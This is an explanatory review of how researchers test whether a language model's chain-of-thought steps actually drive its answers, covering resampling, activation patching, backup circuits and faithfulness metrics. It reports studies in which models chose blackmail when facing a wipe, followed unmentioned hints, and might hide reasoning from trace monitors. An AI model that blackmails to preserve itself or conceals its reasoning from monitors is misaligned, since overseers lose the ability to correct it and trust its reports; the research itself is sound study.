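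Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are after-the-fact rationalisations and do not drive the blackmail. Adding such sentences also had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. This is good evidence that writing these sentences made little difference, but weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was a motive. The formula covers only sentences from the point of removal onward, so an earlier statement about survival remains. The instructions also tell the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails announcing the wipe remain. Macar and colleagues say that their result is not definitive, because their measures do not cover the network's internal activity.

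In a second experiment, a hint about the answer influenced a model that never mentioned the hint. The researchers chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which telling DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B that a professor favoured a wrong answer could sway it towards that answer. They copied the opening of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint, then had the model continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. When influence is spread over many sentences like this, removing one sentence leaves most of the influence in place.

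In a third experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but Macar and colleagues call its causal effect minuscule because the earlier text determined the sentence. They measured the effect as the change in the rate of interview offers when the model writes the sentence, and that rate was already low beforehand. The model could still have based its final decision on this sentence, and if a researcher had removed it, the model would probably have written the same conclusion again.

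Resampling also avoids some of the problems with handwritten edits, such as the inserted mistakes in the 2023 tests. A model may treat an unfamiliar sentence as an error and return to its earlier idea. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had no effect on the surrounding text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for similar sentences the model generated in context. On mathematics problems, however, handwritten sentences had no effect only 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for generated ones, so resampled edits are not always more effective.

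### Runs that are unusual in other ways

Selecting continuations by their first new sentence does not bias the comparison. What the model writes next depends only on the text so far and new random draws, so this selection only determines which sentences replace the original. Selecting by what appears later can bias the comparison, because whatever keeps the idea from returning may also affect the answer.

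For example, suppose that the idea has no effect on the answer, and that 6% of runs end in a short, wrong guess whether or not the original sentence is present. In all other runs, the model states the idea at some point and answers 102. Removing the sentence leaves the success rate at 94%. But the idea never returns in the short guesses, which are all wrong, so its counterfactual++ importance is high even though it has no effect. The measure can also make an important idea look unimportant. This happens if the model leaves the idea out only in runs where the problem is easy for it, because nearly all of those runs will be right.

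Researchers can reduce this bias by cutting a continuation where the idea returns and resampling from there, which keeps runs they would otherwise discard. After several cuts, however, the model may be continuing from text that it would rarely have produced. Researchers can also remove a sentence that should not matter, such as "Let me work this out", and keep only the runs in which it never returns. If these runs also do badly, the filter is selecting poor runs.

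Similarity scores add another source of error. With the threshold at the median, about half of the replacements count as different even if they all mean the same as the original. Embeddings can also rate "7 × 6 = 42" and "7 × 6 = 49" as similar because they share most of their wording, although only one supports 102. Reading a sample of the accepted and rejected sentences would show how often these errors occur.

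### How many continuations are enough

At 100 continuations per sentence, a 144-sentence trace requires 14,400 continuations, and the filters then discard many of them. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates can be unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations start differently. In the 17 × 6 example, three right answers out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 60%. The whole interval is still well below the original 95% rate of right answers, but a smaller effect would be hard to detect.

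Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, generated 1.77 billion tokens to study this noise in two 8-billion-parameter models. They found that much of the apparent change from one step to the next was sampling error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of continuations. With 200 continuations, separate estimates differed by a total variation distance of about 0.045. With ten, they would differ by about 0.2 by the same rule.

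Because answers usually change little between a few sharp turning points, Bigelow and colleagues pool results from neighbouring positions. With 30 continuations per position, pooling worked about as well as taking three times as many samples. But it did slightly worse than using the raw data at the largest turning points, which are often the steps a researcher most wants to find. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reduces computation in another way, by training small classifiers to predict a sentence's importance from the network's internal activity. A classifier trained on resampling scores will also learn their errors, including low scores for steps that the model can easily write again.

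If a model has to work out a removed result again, it may run out of tokens before it answers, so a delay can look like a failure. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested two small models on 89 mathematics problems, comparing continuations of a partial trace with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 model-problem pairs clearly showed a benefit from the partial trace that more tokens could not provide. On one set of problems, a model solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192. Researchers who remove a step should therefore allow enough tokens for the model to replace it, and report unfinished runs separately from wrong answers.

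Even with enough room and enough samples, a continuation without the original idea may contain a different backup. For example, the model may calculate 17 × 6 as 20 × 6 − 3 × 6 = 102 instead of splitting 17 into 10 and 7. The filter will probably accept this run, and the answer will not change. The researcher can find this backup by reading the continuation, but reading will not reveal a latent route, which leaves no sentence to remove.

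## Looking for a backup inside the network

The easiest way to look for a latent route is to ask the question again and have the model answer without a reasoning trace.

### Asking without a trace

If the model answers 102 with no trace, it can reach the answer by a latent route, although it may still have used its written steps when it did write out its reasoning. One right answer may also be luck, particularly on a multiple-choice question, so asking several times or recording the probability of the answer helps.

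A wrong answer makes a latent route less likely but doesn't rule one out. A model that cannot get from the question to 102 in one go may still be able to add 60 and 42 silently once it has written them down. The model may also have needed the trace's extra tokens rather than its content. A researcher can test both possibilities by repeating the check, once with part of the trace in place and once with filler as long as the trace.

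Scalena and colleagues used this check as a filter in their study of the commitment boundary, the point where a model settles on its answer. They dropped all traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and all traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes the most obvious backup, but not backups inside the trace. It also biases the sample towards problems where reasoning helps, as they acknowledge.

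### Activation patching

A researcher with access to the network's weights can also look for a backup inside it. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The numbers these components produce on a particular run are their activations. In activation patching, the researcher records activations on one run and inserts some of them into another.

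Suppose the model solves 17 × 6 with step A in its trace, then solves 18 × 6 with a matching step that ends in 108. The researcher reruns the first problem but replaces the activations at step A's tokens with those from the matching step. If the model now answers 108, its answer depended on what the network had stored at step A. A cruder version, ablation, disables a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated prompt.

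Researchers can patch only the activations at the question, or only those at the trace, to test a latent route and the written steps separately. They can also damage step A while freezing other components at their actual values, as holding UB at 0 requires. But UB is hard to find. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers can read and change every value in a network, but that the values have no obvious meanings.

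### Why testing one component at a time misses causes

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that these experiments inherit the problems of the but-for test. Suppose either of two neurons alone can raise the activity of a third almost to its ceiling, so that activating both adds little. A researcher who disables them one at a time sees almost no change and may conclude that neither matters.

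Mueller expects this to happen often, because engineers can remove large parts of a trained network with little loss of performance. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss causes involving those kinds. Measuring effects on a continuous scale is of limited help, because researchers usually discard effects below a cutoff.

Mueller classifies two earlier findings as preemption. The first concerns how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the output. It also found backup name movers, which normally don't copy the name but start to if a researcher disables the regular ones.

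The second is the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the answer's logit. The direct effect is the change in the logit when the layer's output changes and every other component keeps its original value. The total effect also includes the response of later layers. When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers contributed more than before, as a backup would, while some late MLPs, which normally suppress the leading answer, suppressed it less.

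McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible for an answer, or the layers that compensate for its loss. They suggest approaching this question through Halpern's work on actual causation. Under his modified definition, the layer that acted is the cause, because the definition lets us hold the other layers fixed at their actual values. The direct effect is measured in the same way.

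### Does ablation find the preempting cause?

According to Mueller, simple ablation would find the first cause in a case of preemption, but would find the second only after the first had been disabled. The equations for the 17 × 6 trace support only the claim about the second cause. Setting UA to 0 brings in step B and the answer is still 102, so ablating one cause at a time finds neither when the backup is complete.

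The toy model of self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* gives the same result. A component x normally equals an input u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where f is 0 if x = u and u otherwise. If u is 5, the output is 5 + 0 = 5. Disabling x gives 0 + 5 = 5, so the total effect of x is zero although x produced the whole output.

Mueller's claim can hold when the backup is incomplete. With 70% compensation, ablation still reveals about a third of a layer's direct effect. The effect is smaller for the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling the three main name movers reduced the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. A researcher with a strict cutoff for effect size might discard all three heads, and one who recorded only which name the model chose would usually see no change.

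They then disabled the same three heads while freezing eight known backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total drop of 0.85, about three times the effect of simple ablation. The model still kept two-thirds of its margin, so other components were also supporting the right name.

The backups directly contributed about 0.6 to the margin on the original run and 1.7 after the ablation. Real components can combine overdetermination with preemption, and measuring what each one contributes when nothing is disabled helps show the proportions. Direct contributions don't capture a component's full effect, because a head can also influence the answer through later heads.

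### Proposed remedies

Testing every combination of components would take far too long, so Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. The researcher disables the components already found and looks for others that now matter. Varied prompts also help, because two components that do the same job on one narrow task may behave differently elsewhere. Mueller also proposes testing methods on small artificial networks with overdetermination and preemption built in, where researchers already know which causes a method should find.

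Mueller also advises keeping components that affect other components even when the final output stays the same. In the small model Pythia 70M, Mueller traced what drove a component that continues numbered lists by treating that component's activity as the outcome. This revealed earlier components that detect numbers and increasing sequences, which an analysis of the final output had left out.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much damage removing each remaining head does, first with the main heads intact and then with the main heads disabled, and rank the heads by the increase. In GPT-2 small, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. They also prove that measurements of individual components in an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant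 component.

The method must start from a list of the main heads, and its results are less clear elsewhere. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. A high score shows that a head matters more once the others are gone, but the head may not have been idle before. The backups were already contributing 0.6 originally.

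### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Mueller also recommends both disabling active components and activating inactive ones. Researchers call the corresponding patching methods noising and denoising. Noising inserts an activation from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and denoising does the reverse.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide connections in a network into three kinds of gate to explain what each method finds. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built a toy network in which two heads feed each gate. The first four columns below give each gate's outputs, and the last two give the change when a researcher removes or restores head 1.

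| Gate | Both heads | Head 1 only | Head 2 only | Neither | Remove head 1 (noising) | Restore head 1 (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Noising and denoising therefore both find all the inputs of ADDER gates. Noising also finds all the inputs of AND gates but misses those of OR gates, because the other head keeps the output at 1. Denoising finds all the inputs of OR gates but misses those of AND gates, because restoring one head alone does not change the output. A greedy noising search finds one input of an OR gate. Removing the first head does not change the output, so the search leaves that head out, which makes the second head essential. The order of the search determines which head it keeps.

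Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising to tell the gates apart. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small, removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates combined different functions. Deleting the connections found by the combined search harmed the model more than deleting an equal number found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined search missed fewer backups.

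The labels are less reliable than the logic behind them, because they depend on the assumption that the two methods should find equal numbers of connections. If one method finds many more, some ADDER connections get the wrong label. The share of OR connections also varied with the search algorithm, so these results don't show how common backups are in GPT-2 small.

Noising corresponds to damaging one step in an intact trace, which is a necessity test. Denoising corresponds to restoring one step in a damaged trace, as the True-Thinking Score does in its second comparison. In the 17 × 6 trace, steps A and B feed an OR gate, so the necessity test detects neither, but restoring either one brings back 102. The products 60 and 42 inside step A feed an AND gate. If the rest of the trace is damaged, restoring 60 alone does not produce 102, even though the model may have used it. An OR label fits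 both the parallel and the preemption versions, so it cannot distinguish between them.

The two methods can give very different results on a real component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested a name mover called L9H9 in GPT-2 small. Restoring it in a run on an altered prompt raised the margin by 2.575, but removing it from the original run lowered the margin by only 0.294. The interaction, which they define as the second figure minus the first, is −2.281. In the toy network, it is −1 for the OR gate, +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. The researchers warn that components with different roles can have interactions of the same sign, so a negative value is a reason to look for a backup but doesn't prove that one exists.

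### Do two sufficient causes ever work at once?

In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although examples of preemption already existed. When several components support the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one lowers the total slightly, and a sensitive measure can detect the drop.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example of this in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about images. A group of 21 heads in the model promotes an answer based on prior knowledge over what the image shows. Of the answers that changed when the researchers disabled the whole group, 85.5% did not change when they disabled any single head. A test that recorded only answers would have missed every head in those cases. But disabling individual heads still lowered the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the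 heads are more like inputs to an ADDER gate than like two rocks that would each have broken the bottle.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a case closer to overdetermination. Disabling a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, but disabling a whole block of units did more damage than their separate effects would suggest. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training spreads each feature over many units, and it recommends removing the feature from all of them at once. These results don't show whether any one unit would have been sufficient.

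The heads known as backups do not all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working, so they contribute alongside the name movers rather than replacing them. A fourth, L10H2, does compensate, and its effect on the margin rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are disabled. A fifth, L11H2, hurts performance in the intact model but helps when the name movers are disabled.

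Mueller co-wrote that 2026 paper, which still says only that overdetermination and preemption are likely to be frequent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that overdetermination is ubiquitous in neural networks, but it treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing. A network with an idle spare part is redundant even though only one cause is at work. The evidence for redundancy is strong, but there is still no clear case of two components that are each sufficient and both act on the same run. These experiments also concern parts of a network, so they do not show how often a model draws on two written steps at once.

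### When the answer becomes available

Some researchers look at when the answer first appears inside the network. If it is there before the trace begins, the trace may be post-hoc, and if it appears only during the trace, the model probably needed to write something. But an early answer might play no part in the final one, so researchers also have to test whether the final answer depends on it.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) attempt both. Their problems ask for the value of one variable in a short set of equations, such as A in A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3. For every layer and token position, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from the network's activations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace identified A only 17.9% of the time and B 50.5% of the time. During the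 trace, these figures rose to at least 97%, and each value became reliably readable at about the point where the model wrote it. Nine models showed the same pattern on this type of problem.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. It can also miss information stored in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. Kudo and colleagues therefore patched in activations from a different problem, covering one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the model switched to the other problem's answer. Patching the later steps of the trace often caused this switch, but patching the question seldom did. For Qwen2.5-7B, patching B = 2 + 3 in the question hardly affected the later statement that B = 5, so the model relied little on the early value of B, even though the probes could sometimes read it there.

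The successful patches are good evidence that the model used its trace, but the failed patches at the question are weaker evidence against a latent route. When the researchers altered the question's activations, the written trace still contained the original values, so the model could have taken its answer from there. A patch also counted as successful only if it produced the other problem's exact answer, so the test would have missed a partial influence.

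The same caution applies to what Kudo and colleagues call recency bias, in which the final answer depended mostly on the latest equation containing the relevant information. The equation A = 1 + B appears twice in their traces, once at the start and again after the model finds B. If a patch changes only the first copy, the model can still use the second. As with the major and the sergeant, the result shows only which copy prevails when the two conflict.

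Scalena and colleagues measured availability by stopping the model after each sentence of its reasoning. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that most increased the model's confidence in the answer it would give at that point. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, that increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

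They also tested both sides of the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems by up to 5. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Numbers changed | Changed up to the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the later steps have little or no impact. But when they changed numbers before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, and when they changed numbers after the boundary, they kept everything before it. They therefore tested only the later steps with a backup in place. A fairer comparison would also change the early numbers while leaving the later steps intact.

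The 72% is hard to reconcile with the later steps having no effect. Changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, even though the whole derivation up to the boundary was still available. This does not prove that the model relied on the later steps, because the false numbers may have misled it even if it had not used the true ones. Scalena and colleagues caution that they measure only the answer the model gives when forced to stop, and that later steps may have other functions, such as adjusting its confidence.

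The researchers' probes can usually detect from the network's activations that the model has passed the boundary. But the probes were trained on labels from the truncation experiment, so they predict what the model would answer if stopped. The study therefore shows when an answer becomes available, but not which steps the model relies on when it reads the full trace. A researcher could test that directly by patching in activations that carry a different answer, at the boundary sentence and separately at the later steps, to see which patch changes the final answer.

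## Deciding what an unchanged answer permits one to say

Better access to a network cannot settle every dispute about an unchanged answer, because researchers disagree about what a faithfulness test should establish. Some want to know whether the answer depends on the reasoning, and others whether the reasoning truthfully reports what produced the answer.

### Making a difference and making a contribution

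Swaroop and colleagues define a trace as faithful if the model's answer causally depends on its steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a practical reason for requiring this dependence. People read traces to monitor models, but a model may also go straight from the prompt to the answer. In the paper's example, a misleading hint changes the answer while the trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. A reader of that trace would learn little about why the answer changed.

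On the other view, a model that writes two sound derivations of 102 and uses both has reported its reasoning truthfully, even though either one would have been enough.

McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, argues that philosophers have long confused contributing to an effect with making a difference to it. An event contributes to an effect if it makes any difference to it, however small. It makes a difference, in McDonnell's sense, only if it makes the particular difference that matters in the context. Suppose eight members of a firing squad each fire a shot that would have killed the prisoner by itself. All eight contribute, since each leaves a bullet hole, but no single shooter makes the difference between the prisoner's living and dying. McDonnell does not say which idea is the right account of causation.

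Contribution in this broad sense is too weak a standard for reasoning steps because nearly every word in a trace would meet it, a problem it shares with Lewis's notion of influence. A step counts as used only if it helps produce the answer, and slightly changing the wording around it is not enough.

### The case for testing dependence

In *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, Northcott defends the but-for test against the cases that most philosophers think refute it. He argues that people value causal knowledge because it tells them what they could change by intervening. This is why controlled experiments and most statistical methods in medicine and the social sciences test for dependence. More elaborate definitions of causation fit intuitions about Suzy and Billy better but are less reliable guides to what an intervention would achieve.

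Northcott also found that intuitions about preemption vary. He asked groups of about 40 people whether one event caused another, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). When a meteorite shattered a window just before a second one would have, people mostly agreed that the first meteorite was a cause, with an average of 2.24. In another story, Fred returns an unused drinks coupon to his hotel's reception. The receptionist has plenty of other coupons but gives Fred's to a new guest, who exchanges it for a free drink. People mostly denied that Fred had enabled the guest to get the drink, with an average of 5.59.

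Northcott suggests that the meteorite judgement is an illusion. Overdetermination is rare, so people may have learned to treat an event as a cause whenever it would normally bring about the effect. The illusion doesn't arise in the coupon story because the guest would obviously get a drink anyway. He acknowledges that the ratings alone fit the opposite conclusion just as well, but prefers his own because it keeps causation simple and useful.

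Even if he is right about the word "cause", his coupon story shows that someone can use a thing without depending on it. The guest used Fred's coupon but would have had his drink without it. A hotel deciding whether to collect old coupons needs to know that their return makes no difference, while an auditor tracing a stolen coupon needs to know who used it.

*A question of detail* (2021) offers a different reply to cases like the meteorites. It proposes that people who ask about causes usually mean the event exactly as it happened, and reports that counterfactuals about that event match people's judgements. The mismatch appears only with less specific counterfactuals, such as those used in a faithfulness test that records only the final answer.

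According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, an assertion in a reasoning step is irrelevant and should not be used if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. This strict standard would reject good reasoning that happens to be redundant. For example, a doctor might have a scan and a blood test that each establish the same diagnosis. Reversing either result alone might leave the diagnosis unchanged, but both are relevant to it.

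In the same paper's example of redundancy, a model asked for √144 might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a square-root procedure and match similar problems. Barez and colleagues then say that if the model still answers 12 after "144 = 12 × 12" is removed from the trace, it was not relying on that step. But the parallel routes they describe are a reason not to draw that conclusion.

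Their practical concern is stronger. In one of their examples, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while its trace lists no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trust the trace will look for the wrong fault. Even an accurate trace can mislead them about the remedy if the decision does not depend on the stated reason, because correcting that reason may leave the decision unchanged.

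Barez and colleagues therefore recommend checking that traces are causal, meaning that changing or removing steps would change the answer. Faithfulness, as they define it, also requires the trace to disclose the other relevant computation. To test whether a trace is causal, researchers could edit its text, train a second model to recognise causal traces, or alter the network's activity at each step. Barez and colleagues warn that edited text may be unlike anything the model normally writes, and that changes to internal activity can alter more meaning than intended. All three methods need to allow for backup routes to the same answer if researchers want to learn which steps the model used.

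### The case for testing contribution

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that the usual experiments test whether the answer is a function of the trace alone, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to reflect the model's actual reasoning. It is not sufficient because the model could hide a message to itself in the wording. It is not necessary because the model might work out an easy answer internally, then write an accurate account of how it did so. The internal reasoning would produce both the trace and the answer, so changing the trace would not change the answer, even though the written steps were true.

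Zaman and Srivastava give some evidence for this possibility in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to Barez and colleagues. They borrow a test in which they train a model to forget the content of one written step, then ask the question again with no trace. If the answer changes, the latent route probably relied on what the step described. They applied the test to traces that another test had classified as unfaithful for omitting a hint. For one small Llama model, on every task and with every type of hint, at least half of the traces they could test contained such a step. The standard is lenient because a trace passes if it contains just one such step, and the forgetting may also damage related knowledge.

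Nostalgebraist also compares a corrupted trace to a strange psychology experiment in which a machine takes over your voice. It makes you say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most commonly spoken in Paris is... The machine then switches off, and you must supply the last word. If you say "French", the experimenter calls you unfaithful, although you have only declined to endorse a false statement the machine made you say.

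This is a good objection to treating every ignored mistake as unfaithfulness. It has less force against truncation, which removes text without attributing false statements to the model. Nostalgebraist also argues that a string of dots does not normally help a model as a written trace does, but that claim needs qualifying because filler improves some newer models' accuracy.

Defenders of dependence can reply that a model that does not need its trace could leave revealing things out of it without performing worse. Nostalgebraist expects unfaithful traces when training pushes a model to conceal its reasoning. Concealment is harder when the model needs the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

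But even when an answer depends on a trace, the trace may leave out an important influence on that answer. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that a model had written for questions containing a hint, then gave the model those traces with the hint removed from the questions. The traces alone made the hinted answer more likely, even though an automatic judge had found no mention of the hint in them. The judge detected only 31% of the traces that did mention a hint, however, so some of the traces used in the experiment may have mentioned it.

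The right target depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. Someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs to know what the model could do without revealing it, so the answer's dependence on the trace as a whole matters most. If the answer needs step A or step B but not both, their redundancy does not weaken a monitor that reads both. A latent route is more worrying because the monitor cannot read it. Someone investigating a particular decision by the model needs to know what contributed to it, including steps the model could have done without.

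### From the result to the verdict

A researcher should first state exactly which step changed, what replaced it, what happened to the later text, and how often each answer appeared. An equal number of runs with the original trace shows how much the answer varies without an edit. Reading the text that follows the edit also helps. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts altered reasoning, counts that reasoning as influential if it changes the position taken in either the later reasoning or the answer.

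If the answer stays the same, the researcher should consider what could have replaced the step and choose a test for each possibility.

| Possible backup | When to suspect it | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Another step | The same result, or enough to derive it, appears elsewhere in the trace | Damage the other steps, then compare the answer with the tested step intact and damaged, as the True-Thinking Score does |
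| Regenerated text | The model wrote more reasoning after the edit | Keep the original later text, or remove the idea each time it returns, as in the measurement of resilience |
| Latent route | The model might reach the answer without the written reasoning | Ask without a trace, then with filler and with part of the trace; if the weights are available, patch activations |

One backup can cover for another, so at least one test should disable all the suspected backups together.

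The wording of the verdict should then match the strongest evidence available.

| Verdict | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Not necessary in this context | The answer stays the same under a stated edit, with the rest of the setting also stated |
| Able to suffice | With the other steps damaged, the answer appears when this step is intact and largely disappears when it is not |
| Used on this run | Removing the step's influence changes the answer, either in the ordinary setting or with the backups held to what they actually did |
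| Unused on this run | The step makes no difference in the original setting or when the suspected backups are disabled |
| Undetermined | The evidence fits both use and non-use |

The first two verdicts can both be true of the same step, and neither settles whether the model used it. The third requires a carefully chosen replacement, since a false statement can give the model a new reason to change its answer. The fourth is reasonable because every definition of actual causation considered earlier requires some setting in which the effect depends on the cause, so a step that never matters in any plausible setting can hardly be said to have been used.

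A small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why a researcher sometimes has to say "undetermined". Two components copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Observing inputs and outputs cannot reveal whether the output comes from the first component, the second or both, since all three explanations fit the same results. Preferring the simplest explanation does not decide between the two components. Switching on one component while the input is 0 shows that it is "able to suffice" for an output of 1, but, as with steps A and B of the 17 × 6 trace, it does not show which component acted on an ordinary run.

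### Two result sheets

Suppose a theatre sells 48 tickets at £17 and 35 at £9. A model first estimates the total at about £1,200. It then works out 48 × 17 = 816 and 35 × 9 = 315, adds them, and answers £1,131. A researcher wants to know whether the model used the estimate.

The researcher runs each condition 200 times. When they damage the calculations, they make the total so large that the estimate should expose the error. The table shows how many runs end in the correct answer.

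| Rest of the trace | Estimate intact | Estimate deleted |
|---|---|---|
| As originally written | 196 | 195 |
| Rewritten by the model, with no new estimate | 195 | 194 |
| One product and the total damaged | 5 | 5 |
| Both products and the total damaged | 3 | 2 |

The model gives 196 correct answers when the estimate is changed to £1,900 and the rest of the trace is kept, and its output never mentions the discrepancy. With no trace, it gives four correct answers.

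It is fair to call the estimate unused. The calculations were an obvious backup for it, but the estimate did not help when they were damaged. Regenerated text does not explain the result either, and the model can hardly ever answer by a latent route alone. However, with 200 runs per condition, deleting the estimate could have lowered the success rate by about three percentage points without the researcher detecting it. The report should therefore give the numbers and say that the estimate appears to have been unused when compared with runs in which it was deleted or changed to £1,900.

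Suppose a company's model reviews an expense claim and refers the employee for investigation. In its first reasoning step, the model writes that the invoice number matches one the company has already paid. In its second, it writes that the supplier's address is the employee's home address. The company later discovers that the first statement was false, and the employee asks whether it led to her referral. An investigator keeps the claim file in the prompt, deletes steps without letting the model write new reasoning, and counts referrals in 200 runs.

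| | Invoice step intact | Invoice step deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Address step intact | 198 | 197 |
| Address step deleted | 197 | 61 |

Deleting the invoice step reduces referrals by one in 200, just as deleting the estimate reduced correct answers by one. But when the address step is missing, including the invoice step raises the number of referrals from 61 to 197. The invoice step was therefore not necessary in this context, but it could suffice, so calling it unused would be unjustified.

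When the model is given no trace, it refers the employee in 58 runs, so it sometimes reaches the decision from the file alone. The investigator can tell her that she would almost certainly have been referred even without the false statement, but cannot tell her whether the model used that statement in the original run.

Access to the weights could narrow this down. The investigator would replay the original text and block what the answer draws from one step, while holding what it draws from everything else at its original values:

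- If blocking the invoice step changes the decision and blocking the address step does not, the model used the invoice step, with the address step in reserve.
- If the reverse happens, the model used the address step, with the invoice step in reserve.
- If only blocking both changes the decision, the model drew on both, and each was enough.
- If blocking both changes nothing, the decision probably came from the file.

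These conclusions assume that the investigator has found every place where the network reads each step, directly or indirectly. Finding them all is the hardest part of the work.

### When redundancy becomes an excuse

Someone who wants to defend a trace can always propose another backup. If the answer stays the same after one step is removed, they can say a second step replaced it. If it stays the same after both are removed, they can say the answer came through a latent route. Used this way, redundancy could explain away any result suggesting that a sentence in the trace didn't affect the answer.

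A real claim of redundancy implies that a used step should matter once its backup is gone. Anyone who claims redundancy should name the backup, say how to disable it, and state the expected change before running the test. In the theatre example, a defender might have predicted that the estimate would help the model reject a wildly wrong total. The model accepted the wrong total almost as often with the estimate as without it, which counts against the claim. If the defender then proposes a new backup without independent evidence for it, the verdict should not change.

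The prediction can also succeed. Basu and Chakraborty invented reviews with a single clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose reasoning they had called decorative, the share of steps whose removal changed the answer was higher with conflicting cues:

| Model | Single cue (%) | Conflicting cues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 28 |
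| Claude Opus | 3 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18 | 30 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that conflict makes these models reason. Redundancy would also explain the rise, since steps that point in opposite directions cannot replace one another. But mixed reviews are closer calls, so the models may simply have been less consistent on them.

Redundancy is not universal. In the same study, removing one step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5% of the time on grade-school mathematics, and a single step alone recovered the answer only 1.7% of the time. Explaining an unchanged answer by redundancy therefore requires evidence from the model and task in question.

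Metrics can also be checked against traces whose faithfulness is known. Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate computations must have taken place. They labelled 3,066 traces from ten models and used them to judge existing metrics. Most performed close to chance. The best scores were 0.70 for whole traces and 0.59 for single steps, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They argue that a step's importance to the answer is separate from its faithfulness. Backups may account for some of the errors, which could be tested by checking whether a metric that allows for them agrees with the labels more often.

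*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recommends evaluating faithfulness metrics as a family, because they capture different aspects of faithfulness. This is sensible as long as nobody picks the one favourable result afterwards. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor should treat an "undetermined" result as a lack of assurance, and an investigator should not treat it as proof that a harmful sentence played no part.
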